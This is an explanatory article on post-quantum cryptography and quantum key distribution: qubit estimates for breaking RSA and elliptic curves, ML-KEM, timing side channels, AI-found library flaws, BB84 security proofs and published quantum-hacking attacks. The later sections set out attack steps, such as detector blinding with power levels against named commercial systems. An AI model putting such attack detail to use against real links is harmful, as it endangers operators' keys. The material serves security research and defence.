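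In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware: a flat grid of qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and one microsecond per round of error correction.

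Elliptic curves are easier targets because their keys are much shorter. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the design. Their estimate is for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, but the curves in TLS are about the same size. To avoid helping attackers, they withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that let others verify the gate counts without seeing the design. But soon afterwards, by June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had openly described circuits that need about the same resources.

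Other teams get much lower numbers by assuming different hardware:

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | superconducting grid |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | superconducting grid |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits |
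| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes | cat qubits |

Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that suppress bit flips, one of the two kinds of qubit error, so a design can devote most of its error correction to the other. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, assume no bit flips during the calculation, which in practice would require a qubit to go about a hundred years between flips. They acknowledge that even the two months needed for a smaller demonstration is far beyond anything measured. If flips occur about once an hour, their estimate for RSA roughly doubles to 45,000 qubits.

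*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses arrays of atoms instead. It gives preliminary figures for faster versions of about 26,000 qubits for a 256-bit curve and 102,000 for RSA-2048. According to Babbush and colleagues, basic operations on atoms are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips.

The algorithms are still improving. In November, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search guided by language models to redesign the factoring circuit. One of their designs needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates on 2,433 logical qubits, whereas Gidney's needed 6.4 billion gates on 1,435 logical qubits. They did not estimate how many physical qubits their design would need. Guang and colleagues split the attack on secp256k1 into 102 shorter runs. The largest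 is 3.87 times smaller than the single run they started from, but the runs together require nearly nine times as much computation.

No existing machine comes near these requirements. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest devices at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the best demonstrations at no more than about a hundred logical qubits. National Law Review reports that Google and others think a code-breaking machine could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect one in the 2030s. The qubit estimates for conventional superconducting hardware have fallen about twentyfold for both targets. They are a better guide to the trend than the lowest estimates, which depend on components that nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

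### ML-KEM and the hybrid exchange

The replacement for Diffie-Hellman is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024 as FIPS 203. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, meaning that one side publishes a key and the other uses it to send back an encrypted random secret. Leaving out compression and some details, it works like this, with all arithmetic modulo 3329:

1. The client picks a vector *s* of small secret numbers and a vector *e* of small errors. It publishes a random matrix *A* and *t* = *As* + *e*.
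2. The server picks its own small vectors *r* and *e*₁ and a small error *e*₂. To send a bit *m*, it computes *u* = *Aᵀr* + *e*₁ and *v* = *tᵀr* + *e*₂ + 1665*m*, and sends both.
3. The client computes *v* − *sᵀu*. The large terms cancel, which leaves 1665*m* + *eᵀr* + *e*₂ − *sᵀe*₁. Everything after the first term is small, so a result near 0 means that *m* is 0 and a result near 1665 means that it is 1.

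Without the errors, anyone could solve *t* = *As* for *s* with school algebra. The errors turn this into the learning-with-errors problem, which amounts to finding unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has found a repeating pattern in this problem that Shor's algorithm could exploit, and the best known attacks take exponential time even on a quantum computer. In ML-KEM, the client also re-encrypts the recovered secret and compares the result with the ciphertext it received, so that an attacker can't learn about *s* by submitting malformed ciphertexts.

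Cryptographers assume this problem is hard, as they did for discrete logarithms, but they have studied it for less time. SIKE, another post-quantum scheme in the same NIST competition, went through years of review before researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*).

For this reason TLS deployments usually run both exchanges and feed both secrets into the key derivation, so an attacker has to break both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that NIST compares this to two padlocks on one door. In the common combination of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, the client's share grows from 32 bytes to 1,216 and the server's to 1,120. This adds 2.3 KB per connection, a small increase for removing the danger to recorded traffic. Quantum key distribution would avoid the lattice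 assumption, but the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* favours post-quantum algorithms as cheaper and easier to maintain.

### Deployment and deadlines

The Chrome browser began offering a hybrid exchange by default in 2024, and in October 2025 the network company Cloudflare said that most human-initiated traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. A program calling a model's API, however, gets the hybrid only if its own TLS library and the server both support it. Otherwise, the connection uses only the elliptic-curve exchange, without warning the user.

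On 27 October 2026, NIST published the final version of its migration plan. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Organisations may keep using deprecated methods at their own risk. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) lists earlier dates for the most sensitive US federal systems: 31 December 2030 for key establishment and 31 December 2031 for signatures. Agencies must also support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. The European Union's roadmap sets the end of 2030 for high-risk uses, and Britain's cyber security centre sets 2031 for its highest priorities, according to Live Trading News.

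None of these dates directly binds a private AI company, though a rule due to be proposed by 19 December would extend the 2030 deadline to some federal contractors. The dates also suit signatures better than encrypted conversations, because an attacker can record a prompt sent over a purely classical connection in 2029 and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists.

### How correct mathematics leaks a key

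In late 2023, researchers reported a flaw called KyberSlash in several implementations of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, including the designers' own reference code. Step 3 above rounds a number to 0 or 1, and the code did this by dividing by 3329. On some processors, the time a division takes depends on its input, which here depended on the secret *s*. An attacker could submit chosen ciphertexts, time the responses and work out *s*. The researchers recovered keys on a Raspberry Pi 2 and a small embedded processor, within minutes for one variant of the flaw and a few hours for another.

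The fix replaces the division with a multiplication by 80,635 and a 28-bit shift, which give the same rounding in a fixed number of steps without changing ML-KEM's mathematics. TLS was a poor target because the attack needs many measurements of one key, and clients normally generate a new ML-KEM key for each connection. A service that keeps the same key for months is more exposed.

Programmers guard against such leaks by writing constant-time code, in which secret values never affect which branch a program takes, which memory address it reads, or how long an instruction runs. A compiler may reintroduce a branch or a division that depends on a secret, so careful teams inspect the compiled program for each type of processor as well as the source code.

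Hertzbleed, published in 2022, works even against code that meets all three rules. Modern processors adjust their clock speed to their power use, which depends slightly on the data. A calculation that always takes the same number of clock cycles can therefore take more or less time depending on the data. The researchers used this to extract a key from a server running SIKE by timing its responses over a network, before anyone had broken SIKE's mathematics. Operators can fix the clock speed, but that slows every program the machine runs.

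### Flaws found by AI systems

AI systems have recently found many flaws in cryptographic software, including OpenSSL, a very widely used TLS library. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that his company's system found three of the four vulnerabilities OpenSSL fixed in September 2025, all twelve it fixed in January 2026 and five of the seven it fixed in April. Fort is describing his own company's product, but OpenSSL accepted and published the flaws. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the most serious January flaw was a buffer overflow in code that reads a certain type of encrypted message. The overflow occurs before any cryptographic check, so an attacker needs no valid key.

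In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (July 2026) describe seven bugs that their audit system found in CIRCL, an experimental library from Cloudflare. One came from storing numbers with too little precision in code that splits an RSA key among several holders. The maintainers have fixed all seven.

These are programming errors that a patch removes. An attack on an algorithm would affect every correct implementation, and AI systems have begun to find such attacks too. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme under review at NIST. The expected work to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, and HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its claimed strength. Finding the improvement took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack exploits a symmetry particular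 to HAWK's lattice, and Anthropic says it does not affect lattice cryptography in general, which includes ML-KEM.

The same model achieved a 200- to 800-fold speedup of the best attack of its kind on a weakened AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. The attack needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one key, but TLS changes keys after about 2³⁴·⁵ blocks, so the attack would be impractical even against the weakened cipher. The model found the speedup in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm it.

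## Quantum key distribution: the protocol and its proof

Unlike every key exchange described so far, quantum key distribution (QKD) does not rely on a mathematical problem being hard. One party sends the other light in quantum states that an eavesdropper cannot measure without disturbing them, and both parties discard the key if they find too much disturbance. If the proof's assumptions hold, the key has information-theoretic security.

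By convention, Alice sends, Bob receives and Eve eavesdrops. Alice could be a data centre that stores the reference weight file, and Bob a second data centre across the city. They need a quantum channel and an ordinary network connection. The quantum channel, usually an optical fibre, carries single photons, and Eve may do anything to it that physics allows. The network connection carries all their other messages. Eve may read these messages but cannot alter them without being detected.

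### BB84 step by step

Bennett and Brassard published the first QKD protocol, BB84, in 1984. It encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, the direction in which the light oscillates, using one of two bases. In the + basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the × basis, the two diagonal polarisations mean 0 and 1. Measuring a photon in the basis Alice used gives the bit she sent, while measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and destroys the original polarisation. Eve cannot copy the photon and wait to learn the basis, because the no-cloning theorem rules out any device that duplicates an unknown quantum state.

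Xu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Secure quantum key distribution with realistic devices*, list the steps up to the error estimate and leave the last two as "classical postprocessing". In full, the protocol runs like this:

1. For each photon, Alice picks a random bit and a random basis, prepares the photon accordingly and sends it.
2. Bob picks a random basis for each photon and measures.
3. Over the ordinary channel, both announce their bases but not their bits. They discard every photon for which the bases differ, which leaves about half. This is sifting.
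4. They reveal a random sample of the remaining bits and count the disagreements. If there are too many, they abort.
5. Alice sends Bob parities of groups of the unrevealed bits (whether the number of 1s in a group is odd or even), and Bob uses them to find and correct his errors. They then compare a short hash to check that their strings match.
6. Both apply the same randomly chosen hash function, which turns the string into a shorter one. This is privacy amplification, and the shorter string is the key.

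A small case shows why step 6 works. Suppose Eve knows one of two bits, and Alice and Bob don't know which one. If they replace the two bits with their XOR, Eve knows nothing about the result. For long strings, they can make each bit of the key the XOR of a random half of the input bits. According to *The Security of Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (Scarani, Bechmann-Pasquinucci and colleagues, 2009), Bennett, Brassard and Robert added this step four years after the 1984 paper.

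Alice could not send the weights themselves this way. Most photons are lost on a long fibre, and although Alice and Bob can leave the missing bits out of a random key, Bob would need every bit of the weights. If Eve learns some bits of a random string, they can shorten it to a key she knows almost nothing about, but they could not take back what she learned about a model.

### An eavesdropper who intercepts and resends

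The simplest attack is for Eve to measure each photon in a random basis and send Bob a new one that matches her result. Here are eight photons, with every random outcome chosen to come out at its average:

| Photon | Alice sends | Eve measures and resends | Bob measures | After sifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in + | 1 in + | 1 in + | keep, bits agree |
| 2 | 0 in × | 1 in + | 1 in × | keep, error |
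| 3 | 1 in × | 1 in × | 0 in + | discard |
| 4 | 0 in + | 0 in × | 0 in + | keep, bits agree by luck |
| 5 | 1 in + | 0 in × | 0 in × | discard |
| 6 | 0 in × | 0 in × | 0 in × | keep, bits agree |
| 7 | 0 in + | 0 in + | 1 in × | discard |
| 8 | 1 in × | 1 in + | 1 in + | discard |

Four photons remain after sifting. Eve chose the wrong basis for photons 2 and 4, so Bob's results for them are random, and one of the two is wrong, giving an error rate of one in four, or 25%. Eve knows half the sifted bits for certain once Alice and Bob announce their bases. If they compare 100 bits, the chance that this attack causes no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

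Eve can cause fewer errors by intercepting only 12% of the photons. The error rate is then 3%, and she knows 6% of the bits. Real lines have errors of this size anyway, from imperfect alignment and from detectors that click without a photon, so Alice and Bob cannot tell whether Eve caused them. They therefore attribute every error to her, work out the most she could know, and shorten the key until that knowledge is useless.

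### What counts as a secret key

Alice and Bob want identical, uniformly random keys that have nothing to do with anything Eve holds, including photons she has stored without measuring. Tupkary, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *QKD security proofs for decoy-state BB84*, give the now standard definition. A protocol that produces keys of a fixed length is ε-secure if, for every attack,

Pr[accept] · *d*(real, ideal) ≤ ε.

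Here "real" is the joint state of both keys and Eve's system when the protocol accepts. The "ideal" state replaces the keys with a perfect shared key independent of her system. The trace distance *d* between these states is the best advantage (2*p* − 1, as defined above) that any physical measurement can achieve in telling them apart.

ε bounds the distance between the two averaged over all runs, including those that abort. People often mistake it for the distance once the protocol has accepted. Suppose Eve intercepts every photon, and Alice and Bob accept only if 100 test bits agree. They almost always abort, but in the 3 × 10⁻¹³ of cases in which they accept, Eve knows half of the sifted bits, and the final key may be nowhere near ideal. This still satisfies the definition because it is so unlikely. A protocol that always aborts also satisfies it, so designers must show separately that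 theirs produces keys when nobody is attacking. No protocol can stop Eve from cutting the fibre. Scarani and colleagues suggest, half joking, that her best strategy may be to cut every QKD line until Alice and Bob give up and use something weaker.

Under this definition, engineers can use the key in any other protocol. Suppose Alice uses it as a one-time pad for a file whose first kilobyte Eve already knows. Eve XORs that kilobyte with the ciphertext and learns part of the key. If the key were ideal, she would learn nothing about the rest of it. If that part helped her with the real key by more than ε, she could distinguish the real key from an ideal one with an advantage above ε by watching the pad in use, which contradicts the definition. The same argument covers every other use. Weaker definitions don't give this guarantee. If a proof bounds only what Eve can learn by measuring immediately,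 she may learn much more by storing her quantum state until part of the key is revealed. According to Xu and colleagues, the first security proofs for QKD predate the rigorous definition, which came in the 2000s.

The failure probabilities still add up across sessions. A link that runs one session a minute completes about 5.3 million in ten years, and at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ each the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. An operator who wants a lower total over the decade needs a smaller ε per session.

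### From error rate to key length

The length of the final key is roughly

ℓ ≈ *H*min(*X*|*E*) − leak − 2 log₂(1/ε).

The first term is the min-entropy of the sifted string *X* given everything Eve holds. If her best chance of guessing the whole string is 2⁻ᵏ, the min-entropy is *k* bits. (Proofs use a "smoothed" version that ignores very unlikely events.) The second term is the number of bits Alice revealed during error correction. The third is the number of extra bits removed to make the key nearly perfect, which is only 66 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰, however long the string.

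For very long strings, the first two terms depend only on the error rate *e*, through the binary entropy

*h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

To correct errors, Alice has to send Bob at least *h*(*e*) bits per sifted bit, because a string of *n* bits has about 2ⁿʰ⁽ᵉ⁾ likely error patterns and Bob needs enough information to pick out the right one.

Bounding Eve's knowledge takes a less obvious step. Suppose the key comes from the photons that Alice and Bob both handled in the + basis, and imagine that both had used × for those photons instead. The × photons they did measure were a random sample, so Bob would have disagreed with Alice about a fraction *e* of the time. Theorists call these imaginary disagreements phase errors. The uncertainty principle, in its entropy form, requires Eve's uncertainty about Alice's + bit and Bob's uncertainty about her × bit to add up to at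 least 1. Bob's is at most *h*(*e*), so Eve's is at least 1 − *h*(*e*). Subtracting the cost of error correction leaves

rate = 1 − 2*h*(*e*) secret bits per sifted bit.

At 3% error, *h* is 0.194 and the rate is about 0.61, so a million sifted bits yield about 611,000 bits of key. The rate is 0.84 at 1% error and 0.43 at 5%. It reaches zero when *h*(*e*) = ½, at an error rate of about 11%. Scarani and colleagues calculate that the limit would be about 17% if Eve could only intercept and resend. The 11% limit is lower because the proof covers every attack that physics permits. At 3% error, intercepting and resending gives Eve 6% of the bits, but the proof has to allow for 19%. Processing that includes two-way communication before error correction can tolerate higher error rates.

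Short sessions have a lower key rate than this formula gives, because Alice and Bob can only estimate the error rate from a sample. If they observe 3% errors in 10,000 test bits, they must add a margin of about 1.1 percentage points so that the true error rate exceeds their bound with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰. Adding that margin in Eve's term alone reduces the key rate from 0.61 to about 0.56. With a million test bits, the margin is close to zero.

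### Laser pulses and decoy states

The argument so far requires single photons, but practical systems use weak laser pulses, which contain a random number of photons. With an average of 0.5 photons per pulse, about 61% of pulses are empty, 30% hold one photon and 9% hold two or more.

Pulses with several photons are a serious problem because all their photons have the same polarisation. In the photon-number-splitting attack, Eve counts the photons in each pulse without disturbing their polarisation, keeps one from each multi-photon pulse, and passes the rest to Bob. When Alice announces the bases, Eve measures her stored photons in the right ones and learns the bits without causing errors. Losses in the fibre make the attack more effective. Over 100 km of ordinary fibre, about 1% of photons arrive, so Bob expects to detect something in about 0.5% of pulses. Eve can match that rate exactly,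 and learn the entire key, by blocking every single-photon pulse and sending a small share of the multi-photon ones over a line with less loss.

Alice could make her pulses so faint that multi-photon pulses are rarer than detections. The key rate would then be proportional to the square of the fraction of light that gets through, so a line that passes 1% of the light would have a key rate 10,000 times lower than a lossless line.

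Decoy states solve this with almost no overhead. Alice randomly varies the brightness of her pulses, say between averages of 0.5 and 0.1 photons, and reveals the settings only afterwards. Eve can't tell which setting a two-photon pulse came from, so she has to treat all two-photon pulses alike. Without eavesdropping, a million pulses at the dimmer setting produce about 1,000 detections, 5 times fewer than at the brighter setting. If Eve runs the attack above, she lets through only multi-photon pulses, which are 19 times rarer at the dimmer setting. Bob then sees about 260 detections instead of 1,000, so he and Alice know that something is wrong.

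Alice and Bob also use the detection counts to bound how many of Bob's bits came from single photons (*s*₁) and how many phase errors those bits contain (*e*₁). The key length is then approximately *s*₁(1 − *h*(*e*₁)) − leak − 2 log₂(1/ε). Multi-photon pulses contribute nothing to it. With decoys, the key rate falls only in proportion to the light that gets through. *Finite-key security analysis of decoy-state QKD with source and detector imperfections* (2026) describes this as matching ideal single-photon sources. Mizutani, Kawakami and Kato (2025), in *Finite-key security analysis of the decoy-state BB84 QKD with passive measurement*, call decoy-state BB84 the de facto standard for practical systems.

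### What the proof assumes

QKD removes the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. It keeps several others:

1. The ordinary channel is authenticated. Otherwise, Eve could run one session with Alice and another with Bob, as she could with an unsigned Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. Both laboratories are sealed, so nothing about the bits, the bases or the key gets out except through the protocol's own messages.
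3. The random choices are truly random. If Eve can predict Alice's bases, she always measures in the right one and causes no errors.
4. The devices match their description. The source emits the states in the protocol and nothing else that depends on the bit or the basis, and the detectors respond as the proof requires.

Authentication needs no hardness assumption either, as long as Alice and Bob start with a short shared secret. The polynomial tag in AES-GCM works for this purpose if truly random bits replace the AES outputs. Because they need that secret, QKD extends an existing key and cannot create one between strangers. Alice and Bob can authenticate later sessions with key from earlier ones. Xu and colleagues suggest using post-quantum cryptography to authenticate the first session instead. That would bring back a hardness assumption, but it would only have to hold while that session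 runs. Eve also cannot store a complete transcript, as she could with TLS, because photons she did not tamper with at the time are gone.

The second assumption is harder to meet over long distances. Fibre losses limit a single link to a few hundred kilometres, so longer networks go through relays, and each relay has access to the keys that pass through it. Xu and colleagues describe a 2,000 km backbone between Beijing and Shanghai that uses such relays. A company using such a network would have to trust every relay site along the route.

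Attackers have had the most success against the fourth assumption, by exploiting detectors and light sources that did not behave as the proof assumes.

### Gaps in the proofs

In 2025, Tupkary and colleagues found that the mathematics of QKD security was still unfinished, five years after Xu and colleagues concluded that researchers thoroughly understood QKD's practical imperfections and could manage them. Tupkary's group found no single publication that specified a complete practical protocol, stated its device assumptions and security definition exactly, and proved that the protocol met the definition under those assumptions, in a form that evaluators could check. Researchers had proved many parts, but often for slightly different protocols, and the parts did not always fit together. The list of works with gaps that Tupkary's group compiled includes some of their own, such as *A consolidated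 and accessible security proof for finite-size decoy-state quantum key distribution* (Wiesemann, Krause and colleagues, 2024).

Some gaps come from small choices that look harmless. In iterative sifting, Alice and Bob announce bases as they go and stop when they have enough bits in each basis. Since the totals are fixed, the announcements so far give Eve some information about the bases of the useful photons still to come, and the sampling argument assumes she has none. Other early proofs set acceptance conditions so strict that a real system would nearly always abort. Many proofs also fix the key length in advance, whereas an operator would like to check the errors first and then extract as much key as they allow. The doctoral thesis *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (Tupkary, 2026) includes a proof for generic protocols that set the key length this way, which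 Tupkary describes as the first.

A common strategy is to prove security against an Eve who attacks every photon independently and in the same way, then extend the result to all attacks with the postselection technique. According to Tupkary, this technique had a long-standing flaw, which the thesis repairs. Separately, all known methods of bounding the phase error rate required the detectors to be exactly equally efficient, so the proofs did not cover a receiver with detectors at 20% and 21% efficiency. This problem stayed open for nearly two decades, until Tupkary and co-workers proved bounds for imperfect detectors that the operator has characterised only approximately.

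Proofs also usually assume that authentication never fails and that every message on the ordinary channel arrives intact and on time. On a real channel, Bob may reject a message from Alice as forged and abort, while Alice, unaware of this, keeps her key. *Authentication in Security Proofs for Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) shows that a small change to the protocol extends the existing proofs to this case, under a slightly weaker definition of security that lets one side abort alone.

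With a gap of this sort, a vendor may be quoting an ε that no valid theorem supports, although the gap does not necessarily give Eve an attack. This is a problem for QKD because its main selling point is its security proof.

Since then, Tupkary, Nahar and colleagues (2026) have released a preprint, *A rigorous and complete security proof of decoy-state BB84 quantum key distribution*, with a proof meant to support certification. They are largely the same group that wrote the list of gaps, so they know where the weak points are, but outsiders still need to check the work. The proof also leaves device imperfections to future work.

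Other papers have begun to address those imperfections. The modulator that sets each pulse's polarisation may not settle fully before the next pulse, so each state depends slightly on earlier choices, but many proofs need the rounds to be independent. *Security of decoy-state quantum key distribution with correlated bit-and-basis encoders* (2026) gives a proof that allows for this dependence and needs only partial knowledge of it. *Security framework for practical quantum key distribution with imperfect devices* (Wiesemann, Burniston and colleagues, September 2026) gives a general proof that handles flawed sources and flawed detectors together and still gives usable key rates. The operator no longer has to know exactly how the equipment behaves, but somebody still has to establish limits on how far it can deviate.

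### A one-time pad for a terabyte

Combining QKD with a one-time pad would give the reference weight file information-theoretic security in transit, but the pad needs 8 × 10¹² bits of key. Xu and colleagues cite a system that produced 1 Mbit/s over 50 km of fibre. At that rate, generating the key would take about 93 days. The fastest systems they mention, at just over 10 Mbit/s, would take about nine days.

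Operators therefore usually use QKD keys for AES encryption. Each key is 256 bits, so a 1 Mbit/s link could supply about 3,900 a second, far more than a single file needs. QKD protects the transfer from Shor's algorithm and from any future attack on lattices, but the combination is only computationally secure because it still relies on AES.

Two data centres that accept this reliance have a cheaper option. They already need a shared secret to authenticate QKD, and they could derive AES keys directly from that secret without sending photons. QKD adds forward secrecy if someone later steals the secret.

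Prompts and answers are small enough to encrypt with a one-time pad. An exchange of 10 KB uses 80,000 bits of key, so a link that produces 1 Mbit/s of key could supply about twelve exchanges a second. That might suit a hospital with its own fibre to a nearby data centre. A customer who reaches the model over the public internet has no quantum channel to use.

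## Quantum key distribution: where devices depart from the proof

The security proof for BB84 assumes a source that emits exactly the states in the protocol, detectors that respond as described, and laboratories that leak nothing. Real equipment meets these conditions only approximately. Since at least 2001, researchers have looked for differences that Eve could exploit, and they call this work quantum hacking. In the worst cases, Eve could have copied the entire key while Alice and Bob saw a normal error rate.

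### Pulses with too many photons

In theory, the photon-number-splitting attack can give Eve the whole key over a long fibre by exploiting the assumption that each pulse contains one photon. To do this, she must count the photons in a pulse without disturbing them, which *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues, 2010) called unfeasible with the equipment of the time.

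Decoy states defeat this attack, but only if Alice knows how bright her pulses are and the optical phase of each pulse looks random to Eve. In a laser-seeding attack, Eve shines light back up the fibre into Alice's laser, which changes the brightness or phase of the pulses it emits. If Eve raised the average from 0.5 photons per pulse to 1 without Alice noticing, the share of pulses with more than one photon would rise from 9% to 26%, and Alice would not shorten the key enough. *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (Andriolo, Vasquez and colleagues, 2026) lists laser seeding among the attacks demonstrated on realistic equipment.

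### Blinding the detectors

The proof also assumes that every click in Bob's receiver is the measurement of a photon. Most receivers use avalanche photodiodes, which have two modes. At a high enough voltage, one photon sets off an avalanche of current, which the electronics record as a click. At a lower voltage, the photodiode is an ordinary light sensor that cannot detect single photons and produces a click only when the light exceeds a certain power.

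Lydersen and colleagues found that they could hold the detectors of two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505, in the ordinary mode. An attack would go as follows:

1. Eve shines steady light into Bob's receiver. The resulting current lowers the voltage across the detectors and blinds them to single photons. This took less than 0.8 milliwatts on Clavis2 and less than 0.1 on QPN 5505.
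2. She intercepts Alice's photons and measures each in a random basis, using a copy of Bob's receiver.
3. For each result, she sends Bob a bright pulse in the same state, just powerful enough to cause a click.
4. If Bob chose the same basis as Eve, all the light reaches one detector, which clicks and records her bit. If he chose the other basis, the light splits evenly and neither detector clicks.

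Ordinary interception causes errors when Bob's basis differs from Eve's, but here he detects nothing in those cases. He therefore misses half of Eve's pulses, but he already expects to lose far more than half of Alice's photons. After sifting, Eve and Bob hold identical bits. She then listens to the error correction and privacy amplification, performs the same steps, and gets the same final key.

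The attack works only if the power that always triggers any detector is less than twice the power that never triggers one, because each half of a split pulse must be too weak to trigger a detector. For Clavis2 the two figures were 932 and 647 microwatts, well within the limit. A 932-microwatt pulse lasting 2.5 nanoseconds contains about 18 million photons at the usual telecom wavelength, whereas Alice's pulses contain less than one on average.

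Lydersen and colleagues demonstrated this control over the detectors in both systems. They designed a complete eavesdropping device but did not build it, because one had already worked on a 290-metre experimental link. ID Quantique added countermeasures after the team reported the flaw, and MagiQ said it had discontinued the QPN 5505.

Later patches did not solve the problem. One patch monitors the current through the detector and raises an alarm if steady light is blinding it. *Hacking single-photon avalanche detector in quantum key distribution via pulse illumination* (2020) describes an attack that avoids the alarm by using bright pulses instead of steady light, though it introduces some extra errors. Another defence is a power meter at Bob's entrance, but Lydersen and colleagues argue that the security proof must then include the meter's readings, and that some control pulses may be too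 weak for it to detect.

### Unequal and sleeping detectors

Bob's receiver has separate detectors for 0 and 1, and most proofs assume that they are equally efficient. To reduce false clicks, many systems switch the detectors on only when a photon is due, but the two never switch on and off at exactly the same time. In a time-shift attack, Eve delays or advances each photon so that it arrives when one detector is more sensitive than the other. If the detector for 0 catches 10% of photons at some instant and the detector for 1 catches 2%, then five out of six clicks at that instant are 0s, and Eve gains about 0.35 bits of information per bit of key without measuring anything or causing an error.

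In 2008, Zhao and colleagues tried this on a modified commercial system. According to Lydersen and colleagues, Eve obtained partial information about the key in 4% of attempts, which would only have let her search the possible keys faster than by blind guessing.

A faked-state attack exploits the same flaw more aggressively. If Eve measures a 0 in the + basis, she sends Bob a 1 in the × basis, timed to arrive when his detector for 1 is almost insensitive. If Bob measures in ×, the photon goes to that detector and he probably sees nothing. If he measures in +, it goes to either detector at random, but only the detector for 0 is likely to click, which gives him Eve's bit. The review *Implementation security in quantum key distribution* (2023) notes that either attack would reveal the whole key if one detector were completely insensitive while the other still worked.

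Detectors also need time to recover after a click. Eve can send a flash of light just before Bob starts counting, temporarily disabling some of his detectors. If a detector clicks soon afterwards, she knows it is one that the flash didn't disable. Weier and colleagues tested this dead-time attack on an experimental system in 2011, and their eavesdropper correctly inferred up to 98.8% of the key without intercepting any photons.

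Bob can hide the mismatch in detection efficiency by randomly switching which detector stands for 0 and which for 1. Research on attacks and countermeasures continues. *Energy-time attack on detectors in quantum key distribution* (2026) and *Recovery-Induced Erasure Attack on QKD Systems* (2026) appeared in March, and *Practical Countermeasure Against Attacks Exploiting Detection Efficiency Mismatch in Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) followed in May.

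### Light sent in to read the settings

The proof assumes that Eve cannot probe the equipment inside Alice's and Bob's laboratories, but she can send light in through the fibre. In a Trojan-horse attack, she sends a bright pulse into Alice's transmitter. Some of it reflects off internal components and passes through the modulator that sets the polarisation, so the returning light can reveal Alice's setting before Eve measures the photon. She can attack Bob's receiver in the same way, usually at a wavelength his detectors are barely sensitive to.

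Sajeed and colleagues tested that idea in 2017 on components of the Clavis2. An earlier attempt had failed because the bright pulses caused too many false clicks in Bob's detectors. At a wavelength of 1,924 nanometres, the false clicks fell sharply. The team did not extract a key, but calculated that the attack would succeed against one of the system's protocols.

Stronger light can permanently change the equipment. Researchers have used lasers to alter detectors' efficiency, creating a mismatch that Eve can exploit later. *Spectral side channels of wavelength-division multiplexer in quantum key distribution* (2025) extends this work to the component that combines several colours of light in one fibre.

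### Putting the flaws into the proof

One response is to measure how far a device departs from the ideal, calculate the most Eve could learn from that, and shorten the key accordingly. If a mismatch reveals at most 0.35 bits per key bit, Alice and Bob can remove that much more during privacy amplification. Andriolo and colleagues survey recent methods for calculating this. Some numerical methods search the quantum states consistent with Alice and Bob's observations for the one that leaves them the shortest secret key.

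Security often depends on combining hardware protections with the proof. Optical isolators, which let light through in one direction only, reduce the light from a Trojan-horse attack but never block it completely. A power limiter caps how much light Eve can send in, and the isolators weaken what comes back. Together they limit the average number of photons she receives per pulse. The proof then accounts for the information those photons could reveal.

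Early proofs of this type gave low key rates over fairly short distances, even for small flaws. Later proofs tolerate source errors much better, but some required Alice to wait for Bob to measure each pulse before sending the next. Light takes about half a millisecond to cross 100 km of fibre, so she could send at most 2,000 pulses a second, while the fastest systems send billions. According to the implementation-security review, a newer method removes this requirement.

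These proofs depend on how close a real source is to its ideal, but the review also notes that nobody has yet found a precise way to verify this experimentally. A more basic difficulty, noted by Renner and Wolf (2023) in *The debate over QKD*, is that many imperfections are unknown, especially where temperature and other conditions vary. Before the blinding attack was discovered, an engineer could have measured a detector's response to single photons very accurately and still had no reason to test it with a milliwatt of light.

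### Letting the adversary own the detectors

The other response is to design a protocol that needs fewer assumptions. In measurement-device-independent QKD (MDI-QKD), Alice and Bob both prepare photons in BB84 states and, instead of measuring any themselves, send them to a third party, Charles, who may be working for Eve.

Charles performs a Bell measurement on each pair, a joint measurement that shows how the two photons are related without showing the state of either. For example, one outcome means that Alice's and Bob's bits were opposite if they used the same basis. Charles announces the outcome and Bob flips his bit. Charles knows that one of them had a 0 and the other a 1, but he can't tell who had which.

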